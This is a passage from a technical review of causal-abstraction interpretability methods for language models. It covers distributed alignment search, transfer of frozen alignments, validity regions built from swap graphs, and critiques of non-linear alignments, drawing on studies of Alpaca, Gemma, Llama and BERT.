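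Predictors can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the variable. Campos and colleagues found that much of the success on code came from recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail. For different programs written for the same problem in a new language, all the trained methods had an AUC of only about 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. Some of these features predicted errors on multiple-choice questions, but many were confounded with the topic, the format or the arrangement of the options.

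The results still provide some evidence about the variable. For the Chinese names, an AUC of 0.997 means that few right answers can have low scores, unless nearly all wrong answers score even lower. If the state from correctly answered prompts consistently moves the answer to the right position, it very likely carries that position. The evidence is much weaker for MMLU, where right and wrong answers often have similar scores.

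A more direct experiment would use only prompts that the model answered correctly, both familiar and unfamiliar, and report each prompt's scores as a source and as a base. The data are available in AIMS's *OOD-Prediction*, a dataset listing at Stanford, which contains 142,805 prompts from the five tasks, each labeled by whether the model answered correctly.

### Linear subspaces and prior knowledge

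The first of two limitations that Huang and colleagues discuss is that DAS looks for a linear subspace, while language models may represent some variables in other ways. They reply that counterfactual simulation works with any method of locating a variable, and that linear methods can still be partly successful. This is true, but the limitation still affects how to interpret a low score. If a shift moves the variable out of the old subspace, a low score correctly shows that the old alignment no longer works, but the model may still be computing the variable.

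The second limitation is that someone must first propose the causal model. Huang and colleagues point to automated methods that generate descriptions of what parts of a network do, which could be turned into causal models and tested with swaps. They also argue that partial knowledge is enough, since for MMLU they only needed to know how the model handles multiple-choice questions, not how it does algebra.

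The results give limited support to the claim about partial knowledge, because the average gain over the best rivals was 0.015 on tasks with partly known mechanisms. A pass also shows less when the causal model is partial. Successful swaps on a new algebra question support the claim that the language model still selects an option by its position, but they provide no evidence about the algebra, because no variable in the causal model represents it.

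## Carrying a fixed alignment to new prompts: price comparison in Alpaca and later transfer tests

Researchers can also run the swap test on a new kind of prompt. They learn an alignment on familiar prompts, freeze it, and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the new ones. If IIA stays high, the same part of the network still plays the role of the variable, at least for most of the new prompts. This test needs many new prompts instead of one, but it directly measures the match between the variable and the network's internals, without relying on whether the network's answers are right.

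### Price comparison in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Researchers had previously looked for such alignments only in small models trained for a single task. In the price comparison task, which Huang and colleagues later adapted, Alpaca had to answer "Yes" if a price was between two bounds and "No" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

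The study compared four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- One Boolean (true-or-false) variable records whether the price is above the lower bound. The output rule checks the upper bound itself.
- Two Boolean variables record the comparisons with the lower and the upper bound, as in Huang and colleagues' version.
- One variable holds the midpoint between the bounds. The output rule checks whether the price is close enough to it.
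- One variable holds the pair of bounds, and the output rule does all the comparing.

Suppose the base prompt has a price of $1.50 and bounds of $2.50 and $7.50, and the source prompt has a price of $9.50 and bounds of $3.50 and $8.50. The correct answer to both is "No". The source's price is above its lower bound, and the base's price is below its upper bound. Copying the first Boolean from source to base should therefore change Alpaca's output for the base prompt to "Yes".

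### Learning the size of the subspace

With ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher chooses the number of dimensions, k, by hand. Each token in Alpaca has 4,096 activations per layer, so there are 4,096 sizes to try. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced for this study, learns the size together with the rotation. It puts the rotated coordinates in a fixed order and assigns the variable the stretch between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. In a swap, coordinate number k takes the share

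m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

of its value from the source and the rest from the base. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β determines how blurred the boundaries are. With boundaries at 0 and 300 and β = 50, coordinate 310 lies just outside the stretch but still takes 45% of its value from the source. With β = 0.1 it takes practically nothing. Gradient descent needs the blur at first, because moving a perfectly sharp boundary by a tiny amount would change nothing and give no hint about the right direction. Wu and colleagues reduce β from 50 to 0.1 during training and round all shares to 0 or 1 before they measure IIA.

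They fitted alignments at seven layers and at every token from the price onward. Each fit used 20,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on one GPU. In the successful alignments, each variable occupied only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

### From one set of price prompts to another

On the original prompts, the best site reached an IIA of 0.90 for the causal model with one Boolean and 0.86 for the one with two. The other two causal models peaked at 0.70 and 0.72. Random rotations give a baseline of about 0.50 for the Boolean models and 0.60 for the other two, so the other two scored only about 0.1 above their baseline.

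Wu and colleagues then froze the alignments and changed the prompts in three ways. For the first change, they trained a new alignment with the bounds fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then moved the bounds to $2.51 and $5.51. For the second, they put an irrelevant sentence such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap" before the instruction. For the third, they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

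| Change | Causal model | IIA before | IIA after | Alpaca's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bounds | One Boolean | 0.94 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Irrelevant sentence | Two Booleans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 84% |
| "True" or "False" | Two Booleans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 84% |

These are good results, but each figure is the maximum over all sites, and the best site could be different after the change. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the whole map of scores across layers and tokens with the original map. The correlation was 0.94 for the new bounds, 0.99 for the irrelevant sentences and 0.87 for the new answer words. Much of the difference for the new answer words came from the top three layers at the final token. The network is probably already computing the specific answer word there, which would explain the mismatch.

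Changing the bounds is a hard test because it also changes which prices make the variable true. A price of $4.00, for example, is below the old lower bound but above the new one. If the subspace held the price itself instead of the result of the comparison, an otherwise perfect network would output "Yes" after a swap whenever the source's price lay between the bounds. The causal model with one Boolean predicts "Yes" when the source's price is above the lower bound and the base's price is below the upper one. If prices are spread evenly from $0 to $10, the two agree in about 83% of swaps with the old bounds but only 62% with the new ones. Alpaca's scores of 94% and 95% don't fit that pattern. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt couldn't reveal that the subspace held the price, because it doesn't change which prices make the variable true.

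Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. It still found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always predicting the most common answer (66%). The IIA of all these alignments fell to 0% on the changed prompts. A transfer test is therefore also a good way to filter out alignments that gradient descent found by exploiting accidental structure.

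On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, the IIA of the model with two Booleans was still 0.71, well above the random baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

### Later transfer tests

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts that give one object two colors, for example blue in reality and green in a painting. Other prompts replace the painting with a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation. According to Steele and colleagues, the network stores the colors in a "value slot", and a separate "router" selects which context's color to read out. They used DAS to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls this choice for one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the others.

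They report the flip rate, the share of swaps that switch the model's answer to the other context's color. This is close to an IIA that only counts swaps that should change the answer. In all three models tested, the flip rate was 100% for the kind of context used in training. For other kinds it was 81% to 85% in Qwen2.5-3B, about 92% in Pythia-2.8b and 79% to 84% in Falcon3-3B. Random subspaces of the same size reached 28% to 38%, which is a high floor. Steele and colleagues correct for it with a transfer index:

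index = (flip rate on new kinds − random flip rate) / (flip rate on the training kind − random flip rate).

The three models' averages are 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was 0.7 or more, so two of the models only just qualify. Falcon3's three runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. Subspaces learned on paintings transferred less well than the rest. A subspace learned on sentences about the past also controlled sentences about the future, with flip rates of 81% to 90%.

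Two studies of grammar used the same design with a single direction instead of a subspace. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, learned a direction in one language and applied it to the same construction in others. For instance, a direction that switches "is" to "are" in English might switch "è" to "sono" in Italian. They tested four models on up to fifteen languages, depending on the construction. Transfer was clearly stronger than in two controls, one with unrelated answer words and one with different grammatical constructions. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax.

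In an earlier study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked at English sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place, such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In one version they learned the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh, which makes it harder for the fit to depend on one construction's quirks. Directions transferred to constructions outside the training set, but apparently not between sentences with one clause and sentences with two.

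Both studies measure how much a swap raises the odds of the predicted word over the original one. This can reveal small effects that IIA would miss, but it doesn't show how many answers changed. A direction can have a larger effect than every control and still leave most answers unchanged, so these results are weaker evidence for a fixed alignment than Alpaca's IIA of 0.95.

### The same subspace with a different code

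In the tests with new bounds and new languages, both prompts in each swap were of the new kind. A high IIA on such swaps shows that the variable is still in the same subspace, but only swaps between old and new prompts can show that its values are still encoded the same way. The earlier example with three bits had the same limitation. Suppose the old subspace still holds the variable on the new prompts, but with "true" and "false" reversed, and the later layers read it accordingly. Every swap between two new prompts would succeed, but every informative swap between an old prompt and a new one would fail.

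Something like this happens with days of the week. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it first computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. They learned a separate subspace for each task, so this isn't a test of a frozen alignment. But they also used the two tasks' combined subspaces to copy the state from a question about months into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

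When Feucht and colleagues made swaps from the weekday task into addition, the model's answers were too high by four. For example, it tended to output 10 where they expected 6. The subspace for the result had an IIA of 98.3% within the weekday task, so testing on that task alone gave no sign of a different code. The researchers adjusted their translation for the shift by counting Monday as 5 instead of 1, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

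In another part of the study, Feucht and colleagues trained linear readouts of the sum on addition problems alone, then used the readouts' directions unchanged to push the model toward chosen sums in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved as predicted, but only after the researchers amplified the signal tenfold.

### Why a frozen alignment fails

A drop in IIA can mean that the network no longer uses the variable on the new prompts. Like a low score on a single prompt, it can also mean that the network still uses the variable but represents it in a different subspace, so only the alignment is out of date.

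An experiment by Steele and colleagues shows how drastic the second kind of failure could look. They added a rule to their prompts: blue and green objects go to Anna, red and brown ones to Ben. Qwen2.5-3B applies this rule perfectly. The researchers then learned a subspace that controls which color the model reports. Swaps in it changed the reported color every time, but never changed who received the object. Someone who carried this alignment from color questions to recipient questions would get a score of zero and might conclude that the model ignores the color. Yet a second subspace, learned on the recipient questions, changed the recipient every time. The two subspaces are nearly perpendicular. (In Falcon3-3B the separation was less clean, since the first subspace changed the recipient in 49% of swaps.)

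Relearning the alignment is mainly useful for detecting a variable that has moved within the network. This may have happened if the frozen alignment fails on the new prompts but a relearned one succeeds on new prompts held out from training. The random-weight LLaMA result shows why the held-out prompts matter, and a random subspace of the same size should serve as a control.

Even then, success doesn't prove that the relearned subspace holds the same variable. In the example with Anna and Ben, DAS only had to find a state that determines the recipient, which could be the color or the conclusion "Anna". The second subspace changed the reported color in only 32% of swaps, which doesn't show which of the two it holds. Swaps between prompts with opposite rules could distinguish them. If the subspace holds the color, the model should apply the base's rule to the source's color. If it holds the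 conclusion, the model should output the source's recipient regardless of the base's rule.

Failure to relearn an alignment is also ambiguous. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to find the carry digit that Olmo-3-7B might use when adding long numbers. Simple classifiers could read the carry from the activations, but swapping activations in a subspace found by Boundless DAS produced the complete predicted answer for only 1.6% of held-out pairs in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final one. Dalton notes that the carry might be spread out or stored non-linearly, but the search might equally have used the wrong site, optimized badly or assumed the wrong causal model. Wu and colleagues likewise warn that a failed search doesn't prove there is nothing to find. Repeating the search on familiar prompts with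 the same amount of data would help. If it succeeds there and fails on the new prompts, the computation is more likely to have changed.

A stricter test learns a second subspace and then requires swaps between old and new prompts to succeed. Let R_old and R_new be the matrices for the two subspaces, r a familiar base prompt and x a new source prompt. The swap is then

h′(r) = h(r) + R_old (A R_newᵀ h(x) − R_oldᵀ h(r)),

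where the small matrix A translates coordinates in the new subspace into coordinates in the old one. If both subspaces are the same and A changes nothing, this is the ordinary DAS swap. The researcher has to fit A on some new prompts and test it on others. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies a similar translation to vectors that represent interactions between parts of a task. Direct transfer between two domains was inconsistent, possibly because each domain keeps the same structure in a different subspace. A translation fitted on 70% of the data improved transfer on the remaining 30%, most of all for the kind of interaction that had transferred poorly before.

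### What relearning gives up

The original claim about Alpaca was that a particular subspace holds the result of a particular comparison. That claim implied testable predictions about untried prompts with new bounds. After relearning, the claim is only that some subspace holds the result on each kind of prompt. This is still informative about the network, but the first alignment did not carry over to new prompts, and the second has yet to pass a test on prompts unlike those used to fit it.

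Relearning the alignment can't make the test informative for a single new prompt. Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples per alignment, and even the one-dimensional fits in the multilingual study used 400. The rotation for one token in Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, so one could probably fit a rotation that makes almost any single prompt pass.

With two alignments, someone must also decide which one applies to each unfamiliar prompt. Trying both and keeping the higher score would make false passes more likely. The choice therefore has to follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "use the second alignment when the question asks for a recipient", and that rule becomes part of the explanation being tested.

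## Sorting inputs by where the swaps succeed: language inference, entity binding and facts about cities

Instead of relying on intuition to decide where an alignment applies, researchers can run swaps between all pairs of inputs in a sample, see which inputs the alignment fits, and look for something those inputs have in common. An alignment's validity region is the set of inputs on which it holds to a stated standard. Once researchers have mapped this region, they might be able to check a new input just by working out whether it falls inside.

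### Language inference in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) made an early map of this kind in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Their causal model has a single variable, which records which of the two words is more general, and the model reverses the conclusion if the sentences contain "not". For example, "I see a pug" entails "I see a dog", but "I don't see a dog" entails "I don't see a pug".

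Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about 7 million swaps at one site, one for every pair of roughly 2,600 examples, and searched for sets within which every swap succeeded. They found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. These are small fractions of the data, but if the swaps had affected the outputs at random, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would have been below one in 100 million. The largest set contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "pug"), and they think it covers a coherent area of meaning.

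A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach on harder sentences. The networks had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, for pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". On the hardest test set, BERT got 88% right, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, got 46%. The causal model for this task is a tree that works out how matching words in the two sentences are related, then the phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The researchers tested 13 of these intermediate relations, each as the only variable in its own causal model.

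For each relation, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, kept only those the network answered correctly, and ran swaps in both directions between all pairs. The results form a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if both swaps between them succeed. Li and colleagues later named this the interchangeability graph. In a clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another, every swap succeeds, so the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network on those inputs. Geiger and colleagues used the size of the largest clique to measure how widely each causal model holds.

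BERT's largest clique had 383 of the 1,000 examples. It was for the relation between the two objects' adjectives and nouns, without quantifiers such as "every" or "no" (for example, "odd idea" versus "idea"). The matching state was in the fourth layer, at the adjective of the first sentence's object. The largest cliques for the other 12 relations had 55 to 214 examples in BERT, while those for all 13 relations had only 4 to 25 in the BiLSTM. If chance alone joined half of all pairs in a graph of 1,000 points, the largest clique would have about 15 members, so the BiLSTM's results are almost no evidence of a match.

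Geiger and colleagues also required each clique to contain at least one "impactful" pair, a pair where the causal model predicts that the swap changes the output. Without this rule, a large group of examples that all have the same value of the variable could count as a success even if the network never uses the site. The rule is a minimal safeguard, since a clique of 383 examples contains 73,153 pairs and only one has to be impactful.

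The researchers then compared the best causal model with 22 variants that add or remove a word or two from the phrases the variable depends on. All the variants had smaller cliques, but some were only slightly smaller. When the variable also depended on the subject noun of the first sentence, the largest clique still had 372 examples. The clique sizes therefore support the claim that BERT compares the object phrases, but they don't show exactly which words it uses in the comparison.

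A single failed swap with a member of the largest clique is enough to keep an input out of it, so we learn little about an individual input from its exclusion. If 2% of pairs failed at random in an otherwise perfect alignment, the largest clique in a graph of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly have fewer than 240 members. More than three quarters of the inputs would be outside it, even though each would pass with about 98% of its partners.

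### Different causal models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues also consider cliques too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. They instead require a group of inputs only to reach a chosen interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and they allow different groups to have different causal models.

They call the result a combined causal model. Their example is a network that adds three numbers in a way that depends on the first one. If the first number is at most 3, the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. If it is 4 to 6, the network adds the last two and then the first. If it is larger, the network adds all three at once. For each input, only the variables of the relevant causal model are active, and the others have an empty value.

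One of the available causal models is trivial: its only variable is the final answer. Pîslar and colleagues found that this one passes every swap in every layer they tested on the addition task, because a large enough subspace can always carry everything that matters for the output. Anyone could therefore get a perfect score by assigning all inputs to the trivial model, but would learn nothing about how the network reaches its answers. To account for this, they measure the strength of a combined model as

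strength = 1 − (number of inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (number of all inputs).

Higher strength usually means lower IIA. To balance the two, the researchers set a minimum IIA and fill the groups greedily. For each causal model, they sort the inputs by the number of successful swaps each input is part of, then add them in that order while the group's average IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its causal model and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs until no more can be assigned to any causal model.

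One test of this method used GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, single causal models covered about half of the inputs or less, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, each causal model covered all 64 inputs, even though the models represent different hypotheses about what the layer holds. A validity region is therefore informative only if the required IIA is high enough for some plausible hypotheses to fail.

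There are two problems with applying these results to a new input. First, the procedure produces a list of inputs for each causal model but no rule for inputs that aren't on any list. This experiment had no such inputs because the researchers had tested all 64. Second, a group's score counts only swaps within the group, so it would leave out the failures in the earlier three-bit example, where the false claim failed only in swaps between inputs of different kinds.

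### Bucketing: groups of inputs and a classifier

The method that Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026 is meant to deal with unseen inputs as well. They keep a single causal model, ask for which inputs it works, and train a classifier to recognize those inputs. There are four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the variable, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS). The method is most useful when the IIA is clearly above chance but far from perfect.
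3. Run swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, draw the graph, and split it into groups ("buckets") with many successful swaps inside each.
4. Train a classifier that predicts from an input's features which group it belongs to.

In the third step, a group's density is the share of its pairs joined by a line. A clique has a density of 1, and Li and colleagues require at least 0.98 in all their experiments. They can't just look for the largest possible group because finding the largest clique is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

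Instead they use a greedy search. It starts from the input with the most lines and repeatedly adds whichever input leaves the group with the highest density. It stops when every possible addition would push the density below 0.98. The search does the same from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps the largest group. It then removes this group from the graph and looks for the next one, up to a maximum number of groups. The leftover inputs form a last group that the alignment doesn't explain.

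A large enough group can meet the 0.98 threshold even if one input fails with all the others. For example, a group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, of which 99 may fail, and those could be the 99 pairs that include one particular input. Since the search keeps adding inputs as long as it can, such inputs are likely to be added near the end. For the same reason, the density of a finished group tends to be only a little above 0.98, so a success rate of 98% within a group mostly reflects the threshold. The group's size, the nature of its members and the success rate on inputs not used in the search are more informative.

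The classifier in the fourth step is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features can be labels that people assign, such as an item's position in a list, or they can come from a sparse autoencoder applied to the activations at the aligned site. The training favors setting most of the weights to zero, so people can inspect the few features that matter. Li and colleagues train on 80% of the inputs and test on the other 20%.

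### A logic task with two regimes

The first experiment uses the network from the earlier three-bit example, a version of GPT-2 small that computes o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3. Each bit depends on whether two tokens in the prompt are the same. The researchers deliberately started with an incomplete causal model whose only variable was the final answer, o5. They aligned o5 with a site where the IIA was about 0.78.

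The graph split into two groups, one where o4, the intermediate result "o1 and o2", was always false and one where it was always true. Nearly all swaps within each group succeeded, while swaps between the groups often failed. This suggested that the causal model needed o4 as a separate variable. Li and colleagues then worked backward from the final answer to its parts by repeating the procedure for o4 at an earlier site with a mediocre IIA. That graph split too, and in the better group o1 was always false.

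The network might have learned the formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) instead of the original, because the two are true in exactly the same cases and the researchers had trained it only on prompts and answers. Its answers can't show which formula it learned, but the groups can, and they fit the original formula.

The most useful result of this experiment was a better causal model, and finding the region was a step toward it. The region alone would have been misleading, because every swap within it succeeds even though the claim that the site holds o5 is false, as in the earlier worked example.

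The second group is less convincing because swaps between two inputs with o4 true succeed even if the site does not affect the output.

### Entity binding: the ends and the middle of a list

The second experiment is about how language models keep track of which things belong together. Each prompt has ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer", each with a different person, container and liquid, followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, answers more than 98% of these questions correctly.

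Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the model works out the position of the relevant sentence in the list and then retrieves the person at that position. Suppose the source prompt asks about its second sentence and the base prompt asks about its seventh. If the state at the end of the prompt holds the position, copying that state from the source into the base should make the model name the person in the base's second sentence. For these swaps, the researchers copied all activations at the last token in layer 15 instead of searching for a subspace.

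Among 512 correctly answered prompts, swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of all pairs. The search nevertheless found a well-defined group, mostly prompts that ask about the first three sentences or the last one. The prompts outside this group mostly ask about the fourth to ninth sentences. If all ten positions are equally common, pairs within the group make up about 16% of all pairs but roughly two thirds of the successes, and only about one in ten of the remaining pairs succeeded.

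The network makes errors on fewer than 2% of all prompts, so it is right about the middle of the list nearly as often as about the ends. Its correct answers about the middle therefore come from a mechanism that the causal model doesn't describe. A test of correctness counts such cases as false alarms.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this pattern by comparing positions one by one, and they worked out what happens in the middle. They designed swaps that give a different answer depending on what kind of information the copied state carries. In one example, the base prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. After the swap, there are three interesting answers:

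- "Jam" means that the state carries a position. The source asks about its second item, and the second item in the base is jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means that the state carries the name Ann, and the model has looked up what Ann loves in the base. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that the state carries a pointer to the answer itself, and the model has followed it to the same word in the base. This is the reflexive mechanism.

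The third case could also mean that the copied state already contained the source's answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the base. If the state contained the answer, the model should output "cod" after the swap. It didn't when they swapped states at the layer they studied, but it did when they swapped them one layer later. So at the earlier layer the state holds only a pointer to the answer, which the model can't use to retrieve the word if the base doesn't contain it.

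The experiments used lists of up to 20 items. At the beginning and end of a 20-item list, the position almost completely determined Gemma's answer after a swap. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers followed the name or the pointer, and most of the rest were items close to the predicted position, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

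Whether the name or the pointer matters more depends on the requested word's position in its sentence. The model can only use earlier words, so when it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it can't yet store anything about tea there. It therefore relies on the pointer for questions about the first word of a sentence. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the question is about the person, who comes first, so the pointer probably matters more than the name in the middle of those lists.

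In a normal run, position, name and pointer all lead to the same item, and the model answers correctly even if one of them is vague. A swap copies all three into a prompt where they lead to different items, which is why the failures appear only in swaps.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of item number i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · 1{i = l} + w_ref(r) · 1{i = r}.

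Here p, l and r are the items that the position, the name and the pointer lead to. N is a bell curve around p whose width σ depends on p. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of swaps, and the fitted curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. They then compared the formula's predicted probabilities with the model's on combinations of p, l and r that they hadn't used for fitting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 for giving every item the same probability.

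This formula combines all three mechanisms at every position, in proportions that change gradually along the list, whereas the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one mechanism. The sharp border that Li and colleagues found between the third and fourth sentences is therefore partly due to the threshold. With a laxer threshold, the region would probably have reached further into the list.

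The border also depends on the kind of prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that position explains the middle of a list less well as the list gets longer. Earlier studies had found good evidence for the positional mechanism in lists of two or three items, which have almost no middle. Adding 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the items also made information about position nearly disappear for the first half of the list, except for the first item. If the same thing happens with people and containers, the second and third sentences would fall outside the region, although they are inside it for plain lists.

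### Cities that share a language

In the third experiment, which is about facts, Llama-3.1-8B completes prompts such as "People in Paris speak", and the claimed variable is the city's language. The state at the city's name also carries the country, the continent, the time zone and more, so Li and colleagues used a version of DAS that optimizes swaps both to change the language in the model's answer and to leave its answers about the other attributes unchanged.

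On held-out prompts the IIA was only 14.3%, and only about 10% of the pairs in the graph were joined. Even so, the search found two dense groups, one of mostly English-speaking cities and the other of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a loose group with very few successful swaps. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups from the rest rather than representing language in general.

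The negative half of this conclusion is well supported. The other half is doubtful, because swaps between two English-speaking cities are a weak test. The causal model predicts "English" before and after the swap. A subspace with no influence on the output would therefore pass all of these swaps and fail all swaps between cities with different languages, which is roughly the pattern the researchers found. It would also produce a similar graph. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 10% Spanish-speaking, pairs within these two groups would make up 0.3² + 0.1² = 10% of all pairs.

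The training method makes this a real possibility, because a subspace that does nothing leaves the answers about country and time zone unchanged and so fully satisfies one of the two goals. One could check by putting the state of an English-speaking city into a prompt about a French-speaking one. If the model still answers "French", the subspace has no effect, whereas a language other than French or English would mean that it has an effect but not the predicted one.

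The same check is useful for any validity region. The table below shows how often a site with no influence would pass the swaps within each region, assuming the region's values are equally common.

| Region | Values of the claimed variable | Swaps that a site with no influence would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Logic task, o4 false | true, false | 50% |
| Logic task, o4 true | true | 100% |
| Entity binding, ends of the list | positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 | 25% |
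| Cities, English-speaking | English | 100% |
| Cities, Spanish-speaking | Spanish | 100% |

A success rate of 98% is strong evidence for the position variable because most of those swaps should change the answer. In a group with only one language, no swap should change the output, so a site with no effect on the output would score 100%, slightly better than 98%. The 2021 study's rule that a clique needs at least one impactful pair would therefore have excluded these groups. A region would count as evidence that the subspace represents language only if it contained at least two languages and swaps between them succeeded.

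### The classifier as a quick test for new inputs

Running a classifier takes much less computation than running swaps. It needs the network's activations at one site, or just a few labels, and no partners. The results within each task are encouraging. For entity binding, Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the position of the relevant sentence and another on features from a sparse autoencoder. Each classifier selected unseen prompts that it expected to be in the region, and the researchers ran swaps between those prompts:

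| Classifier | IIA among the selected prompts | Pairs that succeed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the list | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The second classifier is clearly better, and Li and colleagues infer that the network's representations reflect the difference between the groups. That is plausible, but neither score depends on how many prompts a classifier selects. A classifier that selects only the clearest cases will look better than one meant to cover the whole region, so the comparison should include the share of prompts each one selects.

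For the cities, the classifier put 90% of unseen inputs in the right group, which shows that the activations at a city's name contain information about its language. Because the classifier can use all of the site's activations, this result doesn't show that the aligned subspace carries that information.

All of these tests used unseen inputs of the same kind, with other people and containers in the same sentences or other cities in the same prompts. There are several reasons to expect the classifier to be less reliable on a new kind of input.

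The most basic one is that the classifier has to choose one of the groups it knows. It has no way to answer "none of these". The group of leftover inputs doesn't serve this purpose, because it contains the particular failures in the original sample, and a new kind of failure may not resemble them. With a sparse logistic regression, the default is even easy to work out. Its probability for the region is

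P(region) = σ(c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …),

where the f's are the features, most of the w's are zero, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If an unfamiliar input activates only features with zero weight, the result is σ(c), regardless of what the input is. The constant c comes from the original sample, so if most of that sample was in the region, unfamiliar inputs may end up there by default.

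A worse case is a sample that contains no failures, such as one with only the logic inputs where o4 is false. The graph would then be a single group, so a classifier would have nothing to learn. This kind of map can only show borders that run through the original sample.

The prompts with filler text suggest that even a correct border may move. A classifier that uses position in the list would still put the second and third sentences in the region, because their positions haven't changed. The classifier that uses autoencoder features might do better, since the filler changes the activations, but it has only learned from activations in plain lists.

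Finally, Li and colleagues built the groups from inputs that the network answers correctly, but whether it answers a new input correctly is often unknown. The classifier assigns the input to a group either way, so a result of "inside the region" is a prediction about how the input would behave in swaps if it were like the correctly answered ones.

The classifier is therefore best for sorting large numbers of familiar inputs. The graph is more useful for a new kind of input, because one can add the input as a point and run swaps to see which lines it gets. The graph can also show that the input connects to no group, which the classifier can't. The partners for these swaps should come from a region with several values of the variable, and at least some should have a different value from the new input, so that some swaps ought to change the output. It also helps to record the two swap directions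 separately, since a missing line doesn't show whether one swap failed or both.

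## High scores on networks that cannot do the task: the equality and name experiments

Nearly all the alignments described so far match a variable with a linear subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network could store a variable in a curved or tangled pattern, and a researcher who only tries rotations would miss it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the swap test becomes far too easy to pass when alignments can be non-linear. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be close to 100% even on a network with random weights, which can't do the task. An alignment like that may later fail on a new input even though the network hasn't changed.

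### Swaps with an unrestricted map

An alignment map φ rewrites a layer's activation vector as another vector of the same length. It has to be reversible, so that an inverse φ⁻¹ can recover the original. The general form of the swap is

h′(b) = φ⁻¹( φ(h(b)) with the coordinates for X taken from φ(h(s)) ).

If φ is a rotation, this is distributed alignment search (DAS). If φ can be any reversible function, then for every causal model that solves the task there is a φ that makes all swaps succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove this under five assumptions:

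- One can put all possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, and of images with a fixed number of pixels.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have this property with probability 1 when their weights are random (ignoring rounding errors).
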